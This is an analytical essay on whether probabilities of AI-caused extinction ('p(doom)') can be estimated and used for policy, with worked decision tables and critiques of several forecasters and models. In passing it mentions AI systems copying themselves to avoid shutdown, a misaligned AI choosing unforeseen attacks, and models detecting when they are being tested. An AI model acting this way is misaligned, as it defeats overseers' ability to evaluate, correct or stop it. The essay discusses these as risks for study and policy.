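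A forecast can sometimes be correct even though people react to it. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that if the reaction varies gradually with the published figure, and the forecaster knows how people will react, some figure will still be correct after the reaction. Suppose the risk from a technology is 30% if nobody publishes a forecast, and every percentage point in a published forecast prompts precautions that cut the risk by half a point. A forecast of 30% then lowers the risk to 15% and turns out too high, but a forecast of 20% lowers the risk to 20% and is correct.

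The method can fail if people react abruptly. Suppose instead that the risk is 15%, but that if the published figure is 10% or more, governments will impose a ban that cuts the risk to 2%.

| Published forecast | Actual risk if people react gradually | Actual risk if a ban starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | 15% |
| 10% | 25% | 2% |
| 15% | 22.5% | 2% |
| 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 30% | 15% | 2% |

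In the last column, no published forecast can be correct. Publishing a forecast below 10% leaves the risk at 15%, while publishing one of 10% or higher lowers it to 2%. An unpublished forecast of 15% could still be correct.

Nobody knows how people would react to an estimate of the risk from AI. Hubinger's estimate appeared within days in a letter calling for a treaty, but it could just as well have persuaded a rival government that superintelligence was close and worth racing for. Unlike an astronomer calculating an orbit, someone who estimates this risk therefore has to forecast politics, including political reactions to the estimate itself.

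A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that the risk from AI "without safety efforts" may have no clear meaning. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it, and climate scientists can describe a world in which nobody cuts emissions for the climate's sake. But there is no AI without people, and companies work on controlling their systems partly because customers want products that do as they ask. There may be no realistic world in which AI advances and nobody works on making it controllable.

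A forecaster can still give an overall probability that accounts for what people are likely to do, so the commenter goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here. But that probability combines how dangerous the technology is with how badly people are likely to handle it, which forecasters estimate separately for an asteroid. Two forecasters could therefore both say 10% for different reasons, one mainly worried about the technology and the other about how governments will handle it.

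### Possibilities nobody has listed

Grossi doubts that the probability of doom has a value or even a range, because nobody can determine how much probability to leave for unlisted possibilities (the "catch-all"). On this view, people can only give a probability conditional on an assumed value for the catch-all.

Grossi supports this with cases in which people had an invention and still could not foresee its uses. Engineers developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines. Bell Laboratories at first saw no reason to patent the laser because it could not think of a use for it in telephony. Lasers now carry telephone calls around the world through glass fibres. AI could cause a catastrophe, or help prevent one, through uses that may be just as hard to foresee.

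This is a serious problem for anyone who builds an estimate by adding up routes to disaster, because the sum is missing a term. The probability itself is still defined, since "AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100" and "AI does not" cover every possibility. A person can hold a credence in the first without naming a single route, and that credence obeys all the rules of probability. But nobody has calculated it from anything, so Grossi's objection becomes about whether anyone has good grounds for the number rather than whether it exists.

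Election forecasters also face possibilities they haven't listed, such as an unexpected kind of scandal. They can roughly account for these by measuring how far forecasts missed in earlier elections and widening their margins of error to match. AI forecasters can't make the same adjustment because there is no series of earlier AI transitions to show how often experts' lists of possibilities were incomplete.

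### Numbers as values and as power

Other critics are more concerned with how readers interpret the numbers. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that researchers make their intuitions and moral preferences look objective by attaching numbers to them. Their main example is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century, which news reports have repeatedly misreported as a risk of extinction.

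What counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what a person values. Nick Bostrom's early work treated a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By that standard, humanity could live fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress and still have suffered one. Someone who would welcome such a future could agree with Bostrom on every fact and still estimate a lower risk.

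Cremer and Kemp propose studying the risk of extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having. This would remove most of the problem they describe, since people with very different values can agree on whether anyone is left alive. Hubinger's criterion, "kill all humans", is already one they could agree on. Separating the two questions would not settle which dangers researchers choose to study, and Cremer and Kemp suspect that AI gets more attention than climate change partly because facts constrain stories about AI less.

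Grba argues that the "veneer of scientific rigor and rationality" in studies of existential risk serves the technology industry's commercial interests. Leading AI companies warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic, then suggest that only companies with strong internal controls, such as themselves, should be allowed to build it.

In *Prophecy*, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026) places such forecasts in a history that begins with ancient oracles. According to her publisher, Penguin Random House, she holds that prediction's main promise is "domination over others" rather than knowledge of the future. The book also claims that predictions about people tend to be self-fulfilling, and that a free society needs better preparation rather than more prediction, according to University of Oxford's *From Ancient Oracles to AI*. America 2.0's *The Power of Predictions with Carissa Véliz*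 reports that she thinks loud warnings about killer robots distract from the real danger that AI will make authoritarian rule easier.

The objection that predictions can be self-fulfilling is stronger against timelines than against p(doom). If investors believe that AGI will arrive in 2028, they may pay for the chips that bring it closer. People who publish a high p(doom) usually hope that others will act to prevent the catastrophe, although they could also start an AI race by accident.

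The charge about power is harder to assess because critics disagree about who gains. Grba thinks that talk of extinction protects the largest AI companies, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor fear that it will lead governments to restrict AI development. People who dismiss the risk can also have interests. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who reject the case for extinction in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, run an AI company whose work, critics say, will destroy the world. A forecaster's interests are a good reason to ask how the forecaster reached an estimate, but they don't show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

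There is better evidence that the estimates lose their precision when they reach policymakers. As chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan gave her p(doom) as 15% and described this as optimistic about technology. Narayanan and Kapoor would call an estimate optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower. In their view, officials turn experts' numbers back into the vague fears that the experts started with.

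### What political forecasters and Bayesians reply

Tetlock thinks an event can be forecastable even if it has never happened before. In a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, he uses the example of Greece possibly leaving the euro in 2015, which no country had ever done. A forecaster could treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency, and look up how often each happens. Tetlock thinks the same approach works for surprises such as the collapse of the Soviet Union.

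Tetlock's tournaments support him, since some people consistently forecast events better than others even though those events had never happened in quite that form. This undermines Grba's argument that predictions of superintelligence can't be calibrated because its arrival would be unique. Any event is unique if described in enough detail. Grba has a stronger point when he cites Tetlock's finding that even the best forecasters do no better than chance three to five years ahead. Tetlock's later study of borders and nuclear weapons found some skill at forecasting decades ahead, but those subjects change far more slowly than AI.

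Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all this, because their claim is about degree. A forecaster can count real cases in each of Tetlock's reference classes for Greece, but there are no known cases of a species building something more intelligent than itself.

Bayesians reply more generally that a credence never needed a physical model. In Horgan's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky calls Bayes' theorem "a kind of Second Law of Thermodynamics for cognition". It governs beliefs about both whether a supermarket has milk and what causes global warming.

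The comparison is apt. The second law of thermodynamics applies to every engine, but an engineer can't use it alone to work out how much fuel a particular engine burns. Likewise, Bayes' theorem applies to every belief about AI but doesn't determine the starting probability. The reply therefore rebuts the claim that p(doom) is meaningless, but it gives no reason to adopt a particular value or to treat Hubinger's 10% like a probability calculated by an astronomer.

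Bayesians can at least say what evidence would change their minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters and drew up 75 forecasting questions whose answers would substantially change the participants' views on AI risk. This partly answers the charge in the title of Barnett and colleagues' paper that stories of doom are unfalsifiable. If someone says in advance that a certain result would halve their estimate, others can check whether they halve it when that result occurs. But even someone who updates as promised may have started from an estimate that was wrong by a factor of a hundred.

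### Yudkowsky and Soares on outcome and timing

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. They defend this prediction without giving a percentage, and argue that people can know it without knowing when or how it would happen.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares separate "easy calls" from "hard calls". Predicting which numbers will win a lottery is a hard call, but predicting that your ticket will lose is an easy one. Similarly, nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after someone drops it into hot water, but it is easy to predict that the ice will melt. Yudkowsky made the same point about chess in an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*. A spectator who can't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, can still predict that he will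 beat a much weaker opponent, because the spectator knows that Kasparov is trying to win and how well he plays.

It is hard to predict when dangerous AI will be developed. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that when the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first test was six years away. They also note that forecasters on the site Metaculus predicted in 2021 that the first "truly general AI" would arrive in 2049, then changed their prediction to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. MIRI concedes in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* that no sophisticated formal method exists for calculating the date.

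Many physical events have a predictable outcome but unpredictable timing. Nobody can say when a particular radium atom will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within a million years. So an argument that AI timelines are unreliable doesn't by itself show that the outcome is unpredictable too.

Lotteries, melting ice and chess allow easy calls because forecasters have a basis for weighing the possibilities. A lottery has a known number of tickets. Physicists have a tested theory of how likely different arrangements of molecules are, and the ice has melted in nearly all of the likely ones. Chess players have thousands of recorded games. For extinction to be an easy call in the same sense, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to show that systems that kill everyone account for nearly all the probability, not just nearly all the imaginable cases.

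Suppose only one of 1,000 possible goals for a superintelligence is safe for humanity. If developers picked a goal at random, the chance of safety would be 0.1%. But they train systems towards goals they want. If training makes the safe goal ten times as likely as each of the others, the chance of safety is still only about 1%. If it makes the safe goal 10,000 times as likely, the chance is 91%. The number of bad goals is the same in all three cases, so we can't calculate the chance of safety from that number without also knowing how strongly training favours the safe goal.

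Yudkowsky and Soares think training shapes an AI's goals very imprecisely. Quirk summarises their comparison with evolution, which shaped human tastes in a world without ice cream. An observer millions of years ago could hardly have predicted that people would prefer ice cream to all the foods available at the time. Similarly, an AI system might pursue something its developers never intended once it has new options. This is a reasonable ground for worry, but researchers can study and dispute the claim about training, which has far less support than the prediction that ice will melt when warmed.

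Critics disagree about how much of the case rests on easy predictions. Quirk accepts that artificial minds will greatly exceed human ones and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less sure that it would choose to, and objects that the comparisons to physics imply the confidence people have in natural laws. Kraus (2025) argues that the matter is not settled in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Barnett and colleagues write that they expected the book to be full of evidence but found it was not.

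Predictions that seem easy have also failed. The book's example is Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived when her plane broke up in the air in 1972. The website cites a 1903 *New York Times* suggestion that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years to develop. The newspaper reasoned by analogy from the time evolution would need to produce a flying bird. Its conclusion presumably looked safe, but the Wright brothers flew about two months later.

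A weaker claim from the book holds up better. Yudkowsky and Soares say that even readers who can't judge the whole argument should be able to see that "it's not an easy call that everything is going to be fine". Readers can accept this without a measure of possible goals or a theory of training, because lacking either one makes confidence in a good outcome as hard to justify as confidence in extinction.

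## How can decisions be made without reliable odds?

A government cannot put off deciding about AI until someone has calculated the risk, because leaving companies alone is also a decision. Economists usually compare options by expected value: they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose compulsory safety testing would cost 2 units and halve the expected loss from a catastrophe that would cost 1,000. If the catastrophe has probability *p*, testing saves 500 × *p* on average, so it pays when

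500 × *p* > 2,

which means when *p* is above 0.4%. This is the break-even probability.

| Estimate of the risk | Average saving from testing | Saving minus the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (the sceptics in *Roots of Disagreement*) | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| 3% (AI specialists) | 15 | 13 |
| 20% (the worried group in *Roots of Disagreement*) | 100 | 98 |

Testing is worthwhile only if the risk is above 0.4%, so the sceptics should reject it and the worried group should accept it. People who can't agree whether the risk is 1% or 50% can still agree to test, because both estimates are above that threshold.

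The break-even probability depends just as much on how well the measure works. If testing removed 5% of the expected loss instead of half, the break-even probability would rise to 4%, and the AI specialists' estimate of 3% would no longer justify testing. If a measure made catastrophe more likely, no estimate of the risk would justify it. Two governments with the same p(doom) could therefore reasonably adopt opposite policies if they disagreed about how well a measure works.

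### Enormous stakes

The loss of 1,000 might represent the deaths of everyone now alive. Some people also count everyone who would otherwise have been born, which could make the loss a million times larger. The break-even probability for testing then falls to 4 in a billion, so nearly anyone who thinks there is any risk should favor testing.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. One standard reply is that a god might exist who punishes believers. Another is that a 1% chance and a 50% chance of an infinite reward have the same infinite expected value, so the calculation can't rank them.

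The first reply has a parallel in AI policy. Restricting AI might prevent an extinction, but it might also delay a technology that would have prevented a different one. With stakes this high, the decision depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody can estimate either.

The comparison with Pascal is a good objection only to people who think the risk is tiny and argue from the size of the loss. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% can justify testing without counting future generations, because testing saves 50 units and uses up 2. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that even a 1% risk to billions of living people would justify drastic measures, so their case depends on discrediting the estimates.

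People can limit the effect of enormous stakes by ignoring any probability below some cutoff, such as one in a million. But the result then depends on how they describe the danger. If a 1 in 1,000 risk consists of 2,000 separate routes to disaster, each with a chance of 1 in 2 million, someone who applies the cutoff to each route ignores the whole risk. They could instead cap how bad they treat any outcome as being, but then they must justify the cap, and preventing an outcome worse than the cap counts no more than preventing one at the cap.

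### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Deep uncertainty means that analysts cannot agree on the possible outcomes, the model or the probabilities. Several decision rules let them use a range of probabilities instead of one. To compare these rules, suppose the government could also impose a long pause on AI development, which would cost 60 units and remove 90% of the expected loss. The table shows each policy's cost plus the remaining expected loss.

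| Policy | If the risk is 0.12% | If it is 3% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.2 | 30 | 200 |
| Testing | 2.6 | 17 | 102 |
| Long pause | 60.1 | 63 | 80 |

With a single probability, expected value favours doing nothing below 0.4%, testing between 0.4% and 14.5%, and the pause above that.

A government that follows a worst-case rule looks only at the highest number in each row and picks the policy where it is lowest, which is the pause. The weakness of this rule is that the choice depends entirely on the most pessimistic estimate. If the range stopped at 10%, the worst results would be 100 for doing nothing, 52 for testing and 70 for the pause, so the government would choose testing, and adding one adviser with a higher estimate could switch its choice to the pause.

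The government could instead choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between a policy's result and the best result available at the same probability. This rule favours testing, whose regret peaks at 22 units when the risk is 20%, compared with maximums of 59 for the pause and 120 for doing nothing. The rule depends less on extreme estimates, but adding a third policy can change how it ranks the other two.

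Robust decision making, a method developed at the research organisation RAND, extends this idea to thousands of possible futures. Analysts simulate a plan under many combinations of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it until it does acceptably well in most of them. In this case, they would find that testing does badly when the risk is high. They might therefore recommend starting with testing, preparing for a pause, and imposing it if certain warning signs appeared, such as an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

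The method can't test a plan against a future that nobody has thought of, so it also has the catch-all problem. Analysts still have to judge what counts as acceptable. A plan that waits for warning signs works only if the signs appear early enough to act on, and people who expect AI to improve itself quickly doubt that they will.

In the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Applied to AI, this form of precaution rules out requiring proof of danger before paying for testing, but it gives no guidance on how much to spend.

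A stronger version of precaution requires developers to prove that a technology is safe before they build it. Nobody can currently prove this of superintelligence, so the rule would require a long pause, whatever the consequences. But a pause could also do irreversible harm, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead. Applied consistently, strong precaution could therefore forbid both pausing and continuing development.

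### Paying for information first

Another option is to study the risk before choosing. Suppose the government thinks 0.12% and 20% are equally likely to be the right figure. Without more information, its best policy is testing, with an average total loss of 52.3. If research revealed the right figure, the government would do nothing at 0.12% and impose the pause at 20%, with an average loss of 40.6. The research would therefore be worth up to 11.7 units.

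If the pause were not an option, the same research would be worth at most 0.7 units, because unnecessary testing wastes so little. This is a reason to adopt measures that would waste little if they proved unnecessary right away, and to study the risk more before taking drastic ones.

To calculate the value of research, though, the government has to estimate how likely each answer is, the kind of judgement it hoped to avoid. Research may also settle nothing, as happened in *Roots of Disagreement*. And at Hubinger's average of about 1.05% a year, waiting a year before testing would add 5.25 units to the expected loss, more than twice the cost of testing.

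### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The calculations so far leave out the benefits AI might bring people. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk a "social planner" would accept in exchange for faster economic growth. The planner is an imaginary ruler who wants the greatest welfare for everyone.

Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year in their model. With one, there is a probability *p* that AI kills everyone immediately. Otherwise, AI serves human interests and consumption grows much faster, by 30% a year in the main example. The planner values welfare less the later it comes, at a discount rate of 3% a year. The planner is indifferent when

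(1 − *p*) × welfare with safe AI = welfare without AI.

In the main example, welfare without AI is already 99.72% of welfare with safe AI, so the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. (One passage gives this as 0.0028%, which is a slip.)

This result depends heavily on how much people gain from being richer. The main example assumes that consumption can raise welfare only up to a ceiling and that people are already close to it, so even explosive growth adds little. If every doubling of consumption instead adds the same amount of welfare, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45%. Growiec and Prettner prefer the version with a ceiling because it fits most measurements of how people respond to financial risk, but they admit that nobody knows whether those measurements apply to extinction risk.

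The assumed level of today's consumption matters almost as much. The model measures consumption as a multiple of the minimum people need to survive, and the published results imply that today's multiple is about 47,000. This seems far too high. If $47,000 a year were 100 times the minimum, people could survive on about $1.29 a day. The table shows the main example recalculated with lower multiples.

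| Today's consumption, as a multiple of the survival minimum | Highest risk the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| 47,000 (implied by the paper) | 0.28% |
| 100 | 6.2% |
| 10 | 20% |

Growiec and Prettner varied the growth rate, the discount rate and people's aversion to risk, but not this starting point, so their 0.28% is much less reliable than it looks. With a multiple of 100, a planner would build the AI if they believed the AI specialists' 3%, but still not if they believed the worried group's 20%.

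Discounting also has odd effects. In the main example, the planner would accept AI that was certain to kill everyone, provided it did so at least 196 years after taking over. At a discount rate of 3% a year, all welfare after that date counts for only about 0.3% of the total. A planner who valued future people as much as present people would never accept this.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much the planner would pay to make AI safe if nobody could stop its development. Even without a ceiling on welfare, the planner would give up 87.5% of the world's consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. If today's consumption is 100 times the minimum, the share is still 77%. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and this conclusion is less sensitive to the assumptions than the 0.28% figure is. But the planner is paying for complete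 safety, which isn't available, and the model doesn't show how much risk another billion dollars of research would remove.

### The dispute over policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts of extinction, but not to companies or private citizens doing so. Their reason is that a government has to justify its rules to the people those rules burden. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would protect against a speculative danger but definitely harm the people and companies that use those models.

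They want governments to choose policies that suit many different estimates of the risk and "are on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Safety testing would meet that standard if it also caught ordinary security flaws, and catching them was worth at least 2 units. Smaller side benefits could still win it wide support. If they were worth 1.5 units, the net cost would be 0.5 units and the break-even probability 0.1%, so even the sceptics, with their estimate of 0.12%, should accept it.

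Readers of the essay replied that governments should also check how a policy would perform if the risk were high, because a policy that helps when the risk is negligible may be hopelessly inadequate when it is 20%. Some also noticed a tension between the essay's claim that nobody can estimate the risk and its claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor left their argument for the second claim to a later essay. Their appeal to legitimacy has a similar problem, because the people AI might kill have not consented to the danger, just as developers have not consented to the rules.

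One reader imagined reliable but vague news that aliens would reach the Earth in 20 years. Nobody would have a reference class or a theory for predicting what the aliens would do, but governments would surely prepare. This shows that a government can reasonably act without being able to calculate the odds. The case for acting on AI may not be as strong, because the example assumes that the aliens will arrive, while people still dispute whether and when superintelligence will.

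An employee of Metaculus defended numerical estimates, arguing that they make people accountable for their disagreements. In the employee's example, a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack cutting off America's electricity for a day at 1%. A worried person puts them at 10% and 80%. When the attack happens, the sceptic raises the extinction estimate to one in a thousand, while the worried person raises it only to 10.2%.

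The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent, which supports the employee's case in a way the employee doesn't mention. A 1% chance of an attack, with a one in a thousand risk that the attack causes extinction, already adds one in 100,000 to the total, so the sceptic's original estimate should have been at least ten times higher. Nobody could have found this mistake if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible".

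The employee also pointed to Metaculus' forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023. The site's combined estimate was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 45% in late January. It jumped to 70% on 11 February, while some commentators still predicted no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. A government could have used those numbers to decide when to prepare. But the forecasters could follow troop movements and learned the answer within weeks, advantages that forecasters of extinction by AI don't have.

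In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) distrusts the numbers because computers give predictions of doom an "illusory objectivity". He compares AI forecasts with Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and with the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972). The famines did not come on the scale Ehrlich predicted, which is a fair warning against panic. His failed prediction is weaker evidence against the computer model, whose main projection put the collapse in the twenty-first century.

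Other sceptics reject even the timelines. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls it baseless to claim that AI will probably be smarter than people by 2030. Her argument, much like Popper's, is that nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would perform to build a smarter one. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, objects that her argument would apply equally to forecasts of any invention that does not exist yet.

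### Scenarios instead of numbers

Harford doubts that swapping p(doom) values is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. He retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about planners at a maker of mainframes, the room-sized computers that large organisations once relied on. The planners had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but had not seriously considered what kind of machine would supply it. Harford thinks they should have hired a science-fiction writer, because even a perfectly accurate forecast might have been useless to a company whose customers were about to buy laptops and games consoles.

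Unlike a percentage, a scenario can show a government what to prepare for. A 10% risk of extinction could come from an engineered virus or from a slow transfer of power to machines, which would require very different defences. But Brookings' *The rise of the futurists* (2020) warns policymakers against treating fictional scenarios, war games and worst-case planning as predictions about AI. Each added detail makes a scenario more vivid but less probable. Grace's survey suggests that naming a cause can raise people's estimates of a risk, so a government that relies on vivid stories may overestimate it.

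In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) try to keep the benefit of stories without this bias by having one group write them and another judge them. They borrow from a US terrorism insurance programme, in which the Treasury sends insurers a detailed account of a hypothetical attack and the insurers estimate what they would have to pay. One account describes a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium for ten kilometres.

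For AI, an agency would write a scenario and pass it to a separate group of underwriters, the specialists who price risks for insurers. They would estimate how often such an event should occur and how much damage it would do. The agency would add the result to its running total, publish it, and write another scenario. For example, an event expected once in 200 years, with estimated damage of $100 billion, would add $500 million a year to the expected loss.

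Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who relies on past events and only sometimes thinks of new ones. If that analyst had a 30% chance of thinking of the scenario, their estimate would be too low by an average of $350 million a year. Having different people write the scenarios and judge their likelihood should also curb exaggeration, since underwriters can more easily judge a frightening story almost impossible if they didn't write it.

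The probability estimate is the weak point. Under the terrorism programme, insurers mainly have to estimate the size of the loss, which they can work out from the buildings and workers they cover, so the programme is little help as a precedent for estimating how often an unprecedented event will happen. Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters' errors about damage average out to zero, but if underwriters all overestimated or all underestimated the damage from AI, adding scenarios would increase the total error. The total also leaves out disasters that nobody has imagined.

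Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other problems. Their model treats disasters as independent, but one may trigger another. Criminals could learn from published scenarios, and a misaligned AI could choose an attack that nobody had written about. They also warn governments against imposing the strictest possible rules just because someone has imagined an existential catastrophe.

### Thresholds in laws and company frameworks

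Regulators in some industries have set numerical limits on risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can't test an aircraft for a billion hours, but they can test its parts. If a plane has three independent systems for the same job, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This calculation is sound as long as no single event disables all three, the way the tsunami disabled the power supplies at Fukushima.

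*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which reports on discussions at the AI Action Summit, cites the aviation rule but warns against the analogy because participants saw difficulties in setting similar limits for the most advanced AI. Companies more often use capability thresholds, which specify the safeguards a model needs once it can do certain things. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but describes the likelihood of that harm only in words.

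Legislators have also written rules that don't require an estimate of the odds. California's 2025 law on advanced AI defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the law doesn't define those words with a percentage. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Officials can check that number, but it doesn't measure the chance of a disaster.

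A company can set a capability threshold without stating the probability of catastrophe, but the probability still matters. Whoever decides that a certain ability requires stronger safeguards must have some view of how likely people are to misuse it, and outsiders can't examine that view unless someone writes it down. The threshold also depends on tests of what a model can do. The second International AI Safety Report, written with guidance from over 100 experts, found that this testing had become harder because models more often detect when they are being tested.

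According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report summarises the scientific evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations. It therefore doesn't recommend a level of acceptable risk and can't replace an agreed limit. The report found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that most standards for managing AI risk predate today's general-purpose systems, and that companies' newer practices often conflict with established methods of risk management.

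Nuclear regulation shows what a numerical limit would mean for AI. Under safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, the risk that a reactor accident quickly kills someone living nearby should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. The commission put this limit at about 5 in 10 million a year. Superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 averages about 5 in 100,000 a year, which is 100 times the nuclear goal. Hubinger's estimate is about 20,000 times the goal. AI development would fail the nuclear standard on either estimate.

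Engineers calculate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its parts, whereas the AI figures are forecasters' degrees of belief. If regulators applied the nuclear goal to those beliefs, companies would have a strong reason to hire optimistic forecasters, and nobody could prove those forecasters wrong. Nuclear regulators can compare their calculations with experience. Their benchmark is about one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation, and by 2011 there had been three major accidents, about twice as many as that rate implies.
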